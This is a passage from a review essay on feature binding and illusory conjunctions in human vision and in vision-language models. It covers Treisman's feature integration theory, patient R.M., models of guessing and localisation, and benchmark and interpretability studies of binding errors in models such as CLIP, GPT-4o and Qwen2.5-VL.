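Treisman's feature integration theory also starts from separate features, but it treats the separation as a normal stage of vision that attention overcomes. She pictured this stage as a set of maps of the visual field, each for one kind of feature. For a red square on the left and a green circle on the right, the colour maps register red and green, and the shape maps register square and circle. The colour maps don't specify shape. But all the maps record location, so attending to the left picks out red from one map and square from another, and the visual system joins them.

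*Attention and binding in visual working memory* traces much of the early evidence to visual search. People quickly find a target that differs from everything around it in one feature, such as colour. But they are slow to find a blue square among red squares and blue triangles, because no single feature sets it apart and they have to attend to the items in turn.

On this theory, someone who could see features but not locate them should make binding errors even with plenty of time to look. Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman described such a patient, known as R.M., in *Science* in 1995. Two strokes had damaged both of his parietal lobes. *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* (Treccani, 2018) describes the result as a severe case of Balint's syndrome. R.M. was aware of only one object at a time and could not report where it was, even when he stared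 at it.

In one test described in UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, researchers showed the patient a red X and a yellow O, and he said he saw a yellow X. He made such errors even when two letters stayed in view for as long as ten seconds, whereas the volunteers in the 1982 experiments made them only when the display was brief and a second task distracted them. *Illusory Conjunctions of Color and Motion With Shape Following Bilateral Parietal Lesions* describes similar errors with motion, in which he often reported the shape of one letter with the movement of another.

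R.M. could still recognise individual features fairly well. He could search for a target with a distinctive colour or shape, but found it very hard to search for a combination of the two. This supports the fragmentation reading better than the colour-motion experiments do. He had lost something that connects features, so he made more binding errors. If errors came only from sharing between objects, his trouble with locations would not have contributed to them.

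Later work complicates the explanation. Treccani notes that patients with Balint's syndrome process locations they cannot report, since the position of an unseen item can affect how quickly they respond. The location is therefore not simply missing. She proposes that the patients fail to attach features to a location, a step that requires attention.

One of her own patients illustrates this. The patient had unilateral neglect, an inability to attend to one side of space, and had to respond to the colour of a central target while another coloured item appeared beside it. When the item was on the neglected side, the patient was unaware of it, but its colour and position each affected the response time, and the two effects added together. On the other side, the effect of one depended on the other, as it does in people without brain damage. Earlier studies had found that this happens only when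 people perceive the colour and position as belonging to one object. The neglected item's colour and position thus seem to have been represented but not joined. The result comes from a single patient, but it comes closer to showing separate parts than a false report does, because it does not depend on what the patient says.

The same research also shows that the fragmentation has limits. Patients with Balint's syndrome or neglect can still join lines into shapes, even in objects they are not aware of. Treccani concludes that there are several binding mechanisms. Attention seems to matter most for combining different kinds of feature, such as colour and shape, when nothing the person has learned predicts the combination.

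### Features that join wrongly and features that do not join

"Failure to combine" can describe two different experiences. When R.M. reported a yellow X, he had combined a colour with the wrong shape. At other times he described a colour as "floating off to one side", which sounds as if the colour had not joined any shape.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines experiences as having objectual unity when they present qualities as belonging to the same object. The second experience lacks this unity, but the experience of the yellow X has it, even though the display contained no yellow X. A person can therefore experience features together while being wrong about which ones belong together.

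*Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* makes a similar point against Zeki, arguing that nobody consciously sees a form without some surface colour, counting black, white and gray as colours. In an illusory conjunction, the visual system fills in the form with the wrong colour before the person sees it. If this is right, there can be no separate consciousness of form, and binding errors happen before conscious perception, whereas Zeki places the joining afterwards. The argument doesn't rule out separate consciousness of colour, though, because the paper allows that people can be conscious of a diffuse colour without any form, as R.M. perhaps was.

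A typical binding error is therefore weak evidence that the experience itself is disunified, and better evidence that the processes leading up to the experience handled the features separately.

### Whether the brain has separate feature modules

Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, dispute even that conclusion. They argue that the visual cortex registers features in the combinations that tend to occur together, such as the roundness, redness and smoothness of an apple, rather than taking objects apart. If so, ordinary vision has no separate features to rejoin, and the binding problem may be a product of the theory that features start out separate.

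Researchers who looked for cells responsive to motion in one area and to colour in another seldom tested whether those cells also responded to other features. When others varied several features of a stimulus at once, they found that different combinations of orientation, length, direction and speed could activate the same groups of neurons in the visual cortex of ferrets.

They also re-examine the patients whose selective losses made separate modules seem obvious. L.M., known for being unable to see motion, could detect slow movement and also had trouble with some two-dimensional shapes. M.S., known for losing colour vision, also had difficulty recognising objects and faces. These findings weaken Zeki's inference from selective losses to independent systems.

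Their most systematic evidence is a study of more than 300 stroke patients. The researchers tested perception of eight features in each half of the visual field: colour, shape, contrast, location, orientation, glossiness, motion and texture. They then compared the results with the location of the damage. If the brain had a colour module, damage there should go with poor colour vision. They found no consistent link between any of the eight features and damage to a particular region, not even between colour and area V4 or motion and area V5, the textbook examples. The study did find the expected link between damage to early visual areas and blindness in part of the visual field, so its methods could detect at least some effects of damage location.

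This is a serious problem for Zeki, whose account requires areas independent enough to produce their own consciousness. It is less of a problem for feature integration theory, because a brain can code features separately without putting them in separate areas, or even in separate cells.

Suppose colour is +1 for red and −1 for green, and shape is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. One cell's activity, measured from its resting level, is colour plus shape, and another's is colour minus shape. Both cells respond to both features, but half the sum of their activities gives the colour, and half the difference gives the shape.

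| Object | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 0 |
| Green circle | −2 | 0 |
| Red circle | 0 | 2 |
| Green square | 0 | −2 |

If the system adds the activity for a red square and a green circle, it gets (0, 0), the same result as for a red circle and a green square. The superposition catastrophe thus occurs even though no cell is devoted to a single feature. Colour and shape are separate directions of activity across the two cells, and this separation is enough for binding errors to occur.

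Scholte and de Haan attribute illusory conjunctions to the artificial laboratory task. Its displays pair colours and shapes arbitrarily, which removes the regularities that normally guide vision. This could explain why people seem to make few such errors outside the laboratory, although they may also fail to notice the ones they make.

But many ordinary pairings are arbitrary too. Scholte and de Haan introduce the binding problem with a red car and a blue bicycle, and nothing in nature makes cars red or bicycles blue. Zeki starts from the opposite premise, that any form can have any colour, and sees this as a reason for the brain to process form and colour separately. Each premise fits some objects, since leaves are usually green but a car can be almost any colour. Scholte and de Haan also accept that unusual combinations may need additional processing, so a binding problem remains for the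 kind of display that produces the errors. Their theory would gain support if colours rarely migrated away from objects with a characteristic colour, such as bananas, and migrated mostly between objects like cars. The 1982 experiments cannot test this because they used coloured letters, which have no natural colour.

### Separate parts in an artificial network

A vision-language model could be fragmented in two ways. It might hold colour and shape in separate components, with no reliable way to match them for each object. Or its image encoder might keep every pairing while its language model fails to use them, because the two represent things differently and the network connecting them translates badly. To test the second possibility, researchers have to look inside the model for the pairing missing from its answer. In both cases, a mistaken report of a red circle would result from a weak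 connection between parts, and a better-connected model would make fewer such errors.

Scholte and de Haan reject the first possibility. They write that deep neural networks "do not suffer from the binding problem" because the networks never separate features that would later have to be rejoined. Units in early layers respond to local colours and shapes, and those in later layers respond to more complex combinations. The networks do not need a unit for every conceivable combination, probably because natural images contain only a small fraction of them.

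This is too strong as a general claim. Campbell and colleagues found many apparent binding failures in vision-language models, which are deep neural networks. Scholte and de Haan rely largely on networks that recognise objects, and a network can label a photograph "car" without recording which of several cars is red. Their explanation also suggests that networks should fail on scenes that combine features in ways natural images rarely do, such as a crowd of coloured shapes. They list how networks avoid a unit for each combination of features and still generalise to new situations as an open question.

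The fragmentation reading can be refined, because how far a network separates its features depends on its training task and on how features go together in its training images. A network trained only on red squares and green circles would not need to distinguish colour from shape, but one trained on every combination to answer separate questions about colour and shape would. Vision-language models are closer to the second case, since they learn from text in which "red" and "square" are different words.

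In Zeki's theory, different areas of the brain process colour and motion. But a transformer can represent the colour and shape of a patch in the activation vector at one token position, as different directions in the same set of units. A network could therefore represent features separately without having physically separate parts.

### What both readings need

Suppose a system is shown a red square and a green circle and mistakenly encodes a red circle. The system must code colour separately from shape for the red to detach from the square, and it must use the same colour code for both objects for that red to end up on the circle.

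| | Objects share codes | Each object has its own codes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape coded separately | A red circle is possible | Each colour stays with its own object |
| Colour and shape coded as one unit | The system may confuse whole objects, but their features do not recombine | Neither objects nor features mix |

Noise and mistakes in retrieval aside, only the top-left combination allows an illusory conjunction.

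The argument for a shared medium relies on the difference between the columns, which is whether objects share codes, while the fragmentation reading relies on the difference between the rows, which is whether features are coded separately. R.M.'s errors met both conditions, because the letters he saw still shared whatever codes he had for colour, and colour was still separable from shape. He had lost a reliable way of using location to match colours to shapes.

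An illusory conjunction that arises in encoding is evidence that a system represents several objects in a shared medium, and also that it represents colour and shape separately. The sharing is relevant to whether the system represents different objects in one medium, while the separation is relevant to whether it represents the colour and shape of one object together. The error alone therefore cannot determine whether to call the system unified or divided.

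## The case that binding errors show neither

Binding errors may have causes other than the way a system encodes objects, which is the cause both readings assume. A person might report a red circle because they misjudged where the red was, picked out the wrong object, or guessed. A network might do so because its training never penalised the mistake. If causes like these explain most binding errors, the errors are weak evidence about whether a system is unified or divided.

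### Features in uncertain places

Someone looking at a red T and a green O may identify both letters and both colours but locate them only roughly, so the green may seem to be where the T is. *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception* (Ashby et al., 1996) presents a model based on this idea. The model fitted the data from two new experiments better than a model derived from feature integration theory.

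A simple version shows why distance should matter. Two coloured letters stand a distance d apart, and the viewer knows which letter is on the left. Each colour's apparent position is off by a random amount, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The colours swap if the left one appears to the right of the other. The gap between their apparent positions averages d and has a standard deviation of σ√2, so

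P(swap) = Φ(−d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a swap is 50 percent at zero distance, 24 percent when d equals σ, 8 percent at 2σ and 2 percent at 3σ. The viewer identifies every colour correctly throughout, so there need be no interference between the colours themselves.

People make more binding errors between neighbouring items. In an experiment that Lins, Schneegans and colleagues cite in *The Function and Fallibility of Feature Integration*, participants gave a letter the colour of an adjacent letter on about 13 percent of trials, but on only 4 percent when another letter stood between the two. They also tended to place the illusory letter about halfway between the two real ones. A sum of features with no record of position predicts neither result.

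The effect of distance is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Henderson and McClelland attribute most errors between close neighbours to crowding, in which objects close together in peripheral vision make each other harder to recognise. Such errors can persist even when the display stays up for 15 seconds and there is no second task. If nearby objects interfere because they share local units, a locally shared medium would also produce errors that fall off with distance.

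Errors over longer distances are harder to explain by poor localisation. In Henderson and McClelland's own experiments, the target letter and the other letter were always on opposite sides of the point where participants were looking. Participants still mixed up the colours, and how far out the other letter was made no difference. The errors depended instead on whether the target lay just inside one of the digits participants had to report. Poor localisation should not cause errors across the fixation point that are unaffected by the distance between the letters.

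### Separating misbinding from guessing

Ashby and colleagues also called the traditional test for binding errors, which compares them with feature errors, "fundamentally flawed". The test assumes that people spread their guesses evenly, but someone who misses the color of a red triangle and notices the blue of a diamond may well guess "blue triangle", which inflates the count of binding errors.

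The comparison can also underestimate binding errors. Henderson and McClelland used four colours and never gave both letters the same one. Someone guessing blindly should therefore name the other letter's colour half as often as the two absent colours combined, so the researchers subtracted half the colour error rate from the binding error rate. With the digit task, 7.9 percent binding errors and 5.9 percent colour errors left about 5 percent. When participants ignored the digits, the rates were 4.2 and 10.6 percent, which left about minus 1 percent. Participants who had noticed the other letter's colour may have ruled it out before guessing.

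A better method is to model the hidden steps behind each answer. In *Neural Correlates of Visual Feature Binding*, Ro, Pierce and colleagues showed 18 people a triangle and a diamond in different colours for 150 milliseconds. Participants then chose the triangle's colour and orientation from six options. They were right on 35 percent of trials and gave the correct orientation with the diamond's colour on 23 percent. Guessing would have given 17 percent for each.

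The model has separate probabilities for registering the triangle's orientation, the triangle's colour and the diamond's colour, and a further probability, α, for joining the triangle's features correctly. It multiplies the probabilities along each chain of events, then adds the results for chains that end in the same answer. Suppose a participant has the orientation right, registers the two colours with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, and has an α of 0.6. They will register both colours and swap them on 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 22 percent, of trials. They will register neither colour and guess the diamond's colour on only 0.2 × 0.3 × 1/3, or 2 percent, of trials.

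An α of 1 means perfect binding, and 0.5 is chance, because someone choosing blindly between two colours is right half the time. Ro and colleagues estimated α at 0.58 and concluded that many of the errors were genuine. If participants either knew the pairing or guessed, an α of 0.58 means they knew it on only 16 percent of the trials on which they registered the features. But α can't be used to identify the cause of the errors, because poor localisation, forgetting and interference would all lower it.

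### Similar features

Ivry and Prinzmetal (1991), in *Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions*, found that participants swapped similar colours, such as green and blue, more often than dissimilar ones. This counts against the idea that the brain handles location and identity independently, because a rough sense of position should then affect similar and dissimilar features equally. The same pattern appeared with letters in another experiment, where participants named the letter shown in a given colour. After a correction for guessing, they gave the wrong letter from the display on 18.8 percent of trials when the two letters were similar, like T and L, and on 8.3 percent when they were not. They named an absent letter on only 2 percent of trials, so they could evidently see the letters well enough.

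Treisman and Schmidt found no effect of similarity, but they tested whether objects of the same shape and size were more likely to exchange colours. Ivry and Prinzmetal tested the similarity of the colours themselves, and found that similar colours were more likely to change places. They argue that guessing can't explain this, since someone choosing between two colours they have seen has no reason to pick the wrong one more often when it is similar to the right one.

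This counts in favour of interference, which predicts more errors between similar items. It doesn't rule out a role for location, because a simulation by Lins and colleagues produces both effects. In the simulation, the shape of the target letter activates its location, which boosts nearby colours. The colours then compete until one wins. Because the boost is coarse, a neighbour's colour sometimes wins, more often when the items are close together or have similar features. The mistake happens when the system selects a colour, after it has registered each one in the right place.

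### Picking out the wrong object

In *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, Donk (1999) proposed a simpler explanation. A participant asked for the colour of the T may mistake the green O for the T and correctly report its colour. The answer "green T" then looks like a binding error, but the participant has only misidentified a letter. In four experiments with a modified task that could distinguish such confusions from faulty binding, Donk found no sign that faulty binding caused errors in pairing colour with letter. Two more experiments with a standard task suggested that confusion was the likely cause there too.

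In *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well*, Prinzmetal and colleagues (2001) accepted that confusion can produce these reports but argued that it leaves many findings unexplained. Donk defended her view in a reply the same year.

In Prinzmetal's 1981 experiment, participants reported illusory plus signs more often when the two strokes had different orientations. No single circle contained both strokes, so mistaking one circle for the target does not explain this difference. The effect of colour similarity is also hard to explain on Donk's account, because whether someone mistakes an O for a T should depend on the shapes of the letters, not on whether their colours are green and blue or green and red.

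Still, confusion probably inflates the count of binding errors in many experiments. Ro and colleagues chose a triangle and a diamond because more distinctive shapes had produced far fewer errors in pilot tests. Donk would expect this result, but a system that looks up a colour by shape and gets a partial match from a similar shape would also produce it. The two explanations are therefore hard to tell apart when an experiment varies only the similarity of the shapes.

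### Drawing each feature separately

Asking participants to report two features of the target helps distinguish picking out the wrong object from combining features of different objects. Someone who has picked out the wrong object should report both features from that object. In *Independent Sampling of Features Enables Conscious Perception of Bound Objects* (2010), Edward Vul and Anina Rich proposed instead that attention covers a region of space or a stretch of time, and the visual system draws a colour from it and, separately, a letter. If the region contains one object, both features come from that object and the person sees it correctly. If it contains several, the colour and letter come from the same object only by chance.

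Vul and Rich asked people to report both the colour and the identity of a cued letter, and checked whether errors in one predicted errors in the other. For example, they tested whether a participant who reported the colour of the item to the left was also likely to report that item's letter. They found no such correlation across space, and only a negligible one for letters that followed each other in a rapid stream. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* (Vul, Rieth and colleagues, 2019) reports that a spatial correlation did appear when the researchers deliberately jittered the cue's position, which shows that the test could have detected one.

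The result for time has held up less well. In *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain*, Zivony and Eimer (2024) showed 20 people a stream of coloured letters and digits, ten a second, and asked them to report the one inside a circle. Participants chose from a grid of every combination of four colours and four characters. The table compares their answers with two invented cases. In both cases, each feature comes from the target 60 percent of the time and from the items just before and just after it 20 percent of the time each.

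| | Both features from the target | One from the target, one from a neighbour | Both from the same neighbour | From two different neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 36% | 48% | 8% | 8% |
| Whole objects, sometimes the wrong one | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Zivony and Eimer's participants | 48% | 33% | 8.4% | 4.3% |

If participants drew each feature independently, the last two columns would be equal, but they took both features from one neighbour about twice as often as they took one from each of two neighbours. Zivony and Eimer explain this by the timing of attention, which boosts everything present at a given moment and sometimes arrives late. But a third of the answers combined a feature of the target with a feature of a neighbour, which would never happen if participants only picked the wrong object whole. Neither independent draws nor whole-object errors fit the results,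 at least for items shown one after another.

In a later study with Rieth and Lew, Vul and Rich showed participants objects that had two parts in different colours, such as a disc inside a ring. When participants reported colours from two different neighbouring objects, they tended to assign a ring's colour to the ring and a disc's colour to the disc. They rarely reported both colours from the same neighbour. The visual system had apparently bound colours to parts without binding the parts into objects, so the features in an attended region are not completely unbound.

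### What the explanations still hold in common

If binding errors come from independent sampling rather than interference, they should not become more common when objects are added outside the attended region or when the features are more alike. Sampling also doesn't require two objects to share units. A colour map could encode red and green perfectly in separate places, and the system could still sample the wrong one. Uncertain location doesn't require shared units either. Both explanations therefore weaken the argument that a binding error shows features were mixed in a common set of units.

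But in both, the objects still have a good deal in common. A neighbour's green can end up on the T only if the code for green can attach to any letter and the system registers the positions of colours and letters in the same coordinates. The model by Lins and colleagues explicitly includes a shared spatial frame and a single field in which the colours of all the items compete. Someone arguing for a shared medium could locate it at the stage where the system selects a colour, and give up the claim that the objects share units from the start.

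Donk's explanation assumes much less, because even a system with a dedicated code for every combination of features could mistake an O for a T and report the O's colour. The system would still have to check both objects against a description of the target, so their contents would have some access unity, but one could say that of almost any system that can search a display.

### Training that never required pairing

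With networks, another possibility is that they never learned to pair features because they didn't need to. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues made this case in 2022 in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. They studied models such as CLIP, which encodes an image as one vector and a caption as another, and is trained to match each image to its own caption out of a batch.

Suppose each caption names two coloured shapes, drawn from ten colours and ten shapes, with no colour or shape repeated within a caption. There are 4,050 such scenes, and each has one twin with the colours swapped. In a batch with 99 other captions drawn at random, the twin appears only about 2.4 percent of the time. When it does, a model that ignores which colour goes with which shape still has an even chance of choosing the right caption, so it gets only about 1 percent of its matches wrong for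 this reason. Real batches can be far larger, but real captions are far more varied, and exact twins are rare.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that models could still do well on standard image-search tests when the words in the captions were scrambled. They then retrained CLIP, adding captions in which words had been swapped as wrong answers. Its accuracy at choosing between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped rose from about 62 to about 70 percent, where guessing gives 50.

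In 2023 Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues showed that many of the wrong captions in such tests were so odd that a language model could reject them without seeing the image. The gains from this kind of retraining shrank when the wrong captions were more plausible. Researchers also probed the encoders and found that they retain more information about pairing than the matching scores suggest.

If models make binding errors because training doesn't penalise them, the errors should occur even with two distant and dissimilar objects, and should favour combinations that are common in captions, such as yellow bananas. If interference is the cause, errors should be rare in such scenes and become more common as similar objects are added. The lack of a training penalty is also a weaker explanation for models that answer questions in words, since training on questions like "What colour is the circle?" does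 penalise wrong pairings.

The training explanation is compatible with a shared medium and may explain how one arises, since a model that only has to register which features are present can simply sum them. But CLIP's design already puts every object in an image into a single output vector, so binding errors aren't needed to show that the objects share a medium there. The errors may also come from the text encoder. If it gives "a red square and a green circle" nearly the same vector as "a red circle and a green square", the model will confuse the captions even if its image encoder keeps the objects apart.

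## Do the errors of vision-language models follow the pattern of interference?

If interference causes binding errors, a model should make more of them when objects share features, even if the number of objects stays the same. Ku and colleagues infer reusable feature codes from this pattern. The main rival explanation is that a model can take in only a limited number of objects, whatever they look like.

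Suppose one model searches for a red square, and each distractor (an object other than the target) has a 1 percent chance of causing a mix-up if it shares a feature with the target, and no chance otherwise. Another model registers only eight objects, chosen at random.

| Display | Interference: chance of no mix-up | Number limit: chance that the eight objects include the target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 distractors, no shared features | 100% | 100% |
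| 50 distractors, no shared features | 100% | 16% |
| 4 distractors, each sharing a feature | 96% | 100% |
| 50 distractors, each sharing a feature | 61% | 16% |

Interference does not make number irrelevant. It makes number matter more when the objects overlap, so the most telling experiments vary the two independently.

### Searching for one feature or for two

Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, four of the leading models of 2024. In one task, the models had to detect a green circle among red circles, and half of the images contained one. In the other, they had to detect a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither the target's colour nor its shape was unique. Each image had between 4 and 50 distractors, and each task had 1,000 images. The researchers repeated both tasks with rendered scenes of spheres and cubes.

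All four models detected the unique colour perfectly, however many distractors there were. In the search for a combination, they were right about 90 percent of the time with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

This rules out a limit on how many objects a model can register, but not on how many it can tell apart, because the prompt for the easy task was only about whether any shape was green. A model could answer that from a list of the colours present, without telling the objects apart.

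Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, found a similar contrast with a different task. They asked models which quarter of an image contained a target digit, such as a 2 among 5s, with up to 99 distractors. When the target had a unique colour, GPT-4o was right 85 percent of the time regardless of the number of distractors. When the target shared its colour with some distractors and its shape with others, such as a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s, accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew (a correlation of −0.24). But it fell about as much (−0.27) when every digit had the same colour.

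When an image has only one colour, a model cannot confuse one digit's colour with another's, so the decline in that condition must have another cause, such as the resemblance between a 2 and a 5, or trouble binding the strokes within each digit. The other two models fitted the pattern less well. Claude Sonnet 3.5 showed a smaller gap between the conditions, and Llama 3.2 90B did poorly in all of them.

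### Counting objects that differ and objects that do not

Campbell and colleagues also asked models to count up to 20 objects. The objects in an image were identical, varied only in colour or only in shape, or each had a unique colour and a unique shape. Accuracy was high for up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. It was highest when the objects differed in both colour and shape and lowest when they were identical. Four image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion Ultra, had a similar limit when asked to draw a given number of animals or foods.

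The researchers attribute the effect of variety to interference, since the codes of different objects overlap less. But counting identical objects cannot produce a wrong recombination. If a model swaps the colours of two red squares, it still has two red squares. A conjunctive code would not help the model count them, because a unit dedicated to red squares could respond the same way to one red square or to ten. So the low scores on identical objects show trouble telling objects apart, which is a kind of interference but not a binding error, and we can't infer from them whether the code is compositional.

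Variety does not always help, either. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports that models had particular trouble counting when an image contained several types of object. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reports larger errors with multicoloured or patterned objects than with plain ones. The effect of patterns may have little to do with overlap between objects, since a model might count one patterned object as several smaller ones. The difficulty with several types is harder to reconcile with the 2024 result.

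### Feature triplets

Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of recombination more directly by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where the green triangle shares its colour with the X and its shape with the yellow triangle. A model that looks up the shape that goes with green will find both X and triangle, and if it looks up the colour that goes with triangle, it will find both green and yellow. If it then wrongly joins X with yellow, it reports a yellow X.

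The researchers asked the same four models to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They scored each list by its edit distance from the correct one, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Both these models and the image generators, which drew scenes from descriptions, made the most errors on scenes with the most triplets.

Scenes with more objects tend to contain more triplets. If an experimenter picks each object's colour and shape at random from six colours and six shapes, a scene of ten objects has about 17 triplets on average and a scene of fifteen has about 64. Campbell and colleagues therefore varied the range of colours and shapes, so that scenes with similar numbers of objects could contain few triplets or many. Errors still rose with the number of triplets, but they also rose with the number of objects, which the researchers take as a sign of a general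 capacity limit.

There are two reasons not to read these errors simply as recombinations. First, edit distance treats a missing object, an invented colour and a recombination as the same kind of error. It doesn't separate features borrowed from the display from features absent from it, as Treisman and Schmidt did. Second, a binding error does not require a triplet. A red square and a green circle contain no triplet, yet a model could still report a red circle. The number of triplets measures how much the objects in a scene share features, so it tests whether this overlap makes errors more common, not whether a plain sum of features causes them.

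### One image or three

Campbell and colleagues' last experiment tested whether separating the objects would help. The models saw one pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, for example the same shape but different colours. The six objects appeared either in one image or in three images of two objects each. In a separate task, the models had to name all the features.

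| Model | Analogy, one image | Analogy, three images | Naming all features, one image | Naming all features, three images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91% | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4v fits the theory best, since splitting the image removed its mistakes in naming features and nearly all its mistakes in the analogy. Gemini Ultra 1.5 does not fit, because it named every feature correctly in the single image but did barely better on the analogy than guessing between two pairs. Its problem was probably with relations rather than with keeping the objects' features apart.

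The experiment shows that splitting the image improves performance, but not why. Each of the three images has fewer objects as well as less overlap, so a simple limit on how many objects the model can handle would predict the same improvement.

### Changing the distractors but not their number

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, come closer to separating the two explanations. They asked three Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B) whether an image contained a solid yellow square or, in rendered scenes, a solid yellow cube. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The images contained 4 to 256 objects, and 1,250 people searched the same images. The question stayed the same while the distractors changed.

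| Distractors, in a display of 128 objects with a target | Distractors that share colour or shape with the target | Models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Blue squares | 127 of 127 | under 5% at every display size |
| Yellow circles and blue squares | 127 of 127 | rise with display size |
| Yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles | 85 of 127 | higher still, reaching 40–50% in large displays |

The results with blue squares show that sharing a feature with the target is not enough to cause errors. The blue squares all had the target's shape, but the target was the only yellow object, so its colour was enough to identify it. The models nearly always answered correctly, even with 256 objects. A limit that applied to objects of every kind would have produced many more errors.

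In the last row, a third of the distractors were blue circles, which share neither color nor shape with a yellow square. The models did worse here than when every distractor shared a feature with the target, which seems at first to contradict interference. People did better, probably because they ignored everything blue and checked only the yellow objects, which were now fewer.

Feature triplets offer an explanation that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. Yellow circles and blue squares share no features, so when a display has only these, no triplet includes both. A blue circle links them because it has the shape of one and the colour of the other, and the combination missing from this set is the target, a yellow square. A display with blue circles therefore has less overlap with the target but more triplets that could produce it by mistake. The models' errors increased with the number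 of triplets, and when blue circles were included, the models tended to answer that the target was present when it was not.

Other results show that whether the models report absent targets or miss present ones depends on more than interference. In one task, the target was a solid yellow square and the distractors were yellow circles, blue squares and textured yellow squares. In the rendered version, the models almost never reported an absent target and missed a present one up to 79 percent of the time, although the distractors again supplied every feature of the target and would be expected to cause false reports. When all the distractors were textured yellow squares, the models missed about half the targets in the largest displays, even though the lack of texture alone distinguished the target. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models give a default answer when a display is too complex.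 If so, a false "present" may be a default answer rather than a binding error.

### Overlap measured inside open models

All of these experiments infer overlap from the images, but researchers can measure it directly in open models, whose internal activity is accessible. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*.

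They looked for concept vectors, which are directions in the model's activity that each stand for a particular thing, such as red or a red square. To find the vector for a red square, they showed the model a single red square in 81 positions, averaged the activity, subtracted the average for all images, and scaled the result to length 1. For 36 combinations of colour and shape, the vectors for two objects were closer when the objects shared a colour or shape than when they shared neither.

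A direction that tracks redness might play no part in how the model answers. To check, the researchers altered the activity while the model was looking at an image. If the vector h at some token position contains a certain amount of the red direction, they removed that amount and added the same amount of the blue direction:

h′ = h − (h · v_red) v_red + (h · v_red) v_blue

If the dot product h · v_red is 3, the intervention subtracts three units of red and adds three units of blue. When it works, a model shown a red flower describes it as blue. This method, called steering, is a causal test of whether the model uses the direction.

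| What the researchers changed | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object in a photograph | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour and shape together, in drawn scenes | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Shape of an object in a photograph | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |

The middle row uses a strict standard for success, which required the model to report the new object, stop reporting the old one, and still report a third object correctly. Using trained classifiers to find the vectors instead raised InternVL's score on this task to 46.8 percent and its score on shapes in photographs to 22 percent.

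Classifiers trained to detect colours were right more than 99 percent of the time, but the directions they learned changed the colour that Qwen and Gemma reported only 3.7 percent of the time. A direction can therefore predict what is in an image almost perfectly even if the model doesn't rely on it.

Savietto and colleagues then ran a search task with 2 to 40 distractors. For each image, they found the distractor whose concept vector was most similar to the target's. They then grouped the images by that similarity and compared the model's accuracy across the groups.

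| Model | Correlation between similarity and accuracy, images with the target | The same, images without the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma | −0.97 | −0.69 |

The more similar the closest distractor was to the target, the more often a model missed a target that was there and the more often it reported one that wasn't. The researchers took the vectors from images of single objects, so crowding could not have affected the overlap they measured. The correlations are strong, though the paper's conclusion slightly overstates them by putting them all above 0.83 in size. Gemma's was −0.69 when there was no target. Grouping the images averages out the differences between them, so the correlations describe a trend and don't measure how well overlap predicts an individual answer.

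Crowding is unlikely to explain this trend. The researchers chose the number of distractors and the proportion sharing a feature independently, and nearly every image contained just four kinds of object, however many objects it had. A crowded image was therefore not much more likely than a sparse one to contain a close match. But the correlations combine images with different numbers of objects, so we can't tell from them whether the number still had an effect when no distractor shared a feature with the target, though the same images could be used to test this.

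Steering shows that the directions causally affect the models' reports of colour and, less reliably, of shape. But the link between overlap and errors is only correlational, because nobody changed the overlap. A causal test would move the vectors for two objects further apart without changing the image, and check whether errors became rarer.

The geometry of a model's representations seems to matter beyond how alike things look. In another task, the models had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a given colour. Similarity between concept vectors predicted the models' confidence better than distance on the colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 compared with 0.60 to 0.66. The two measures predicted which colour a model chose about equally well.

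### Compositional patterns and where attention goes

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model's code looks compositional or conjunctive. They showed Qwen2.5-VL single letters in four colours and four shapes, and measured how similar its activity was for each pair of the 16 combinations. They then compared these similarities with those an ideal code of each type would produce.

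| Pair of objects | Compositional code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| The same combination | 1 | 1 |
| One shared feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| No shared features | 0 | 0 |

Qwen's similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. In both ideal patterns an object is most similar to itself, and with the values in this table the two patterns have a correlation of 0.63 with each other. A purely compositional code would therefore also have a correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so Qwen's 0.63 isn't evidence that the code is partly conjunctive.

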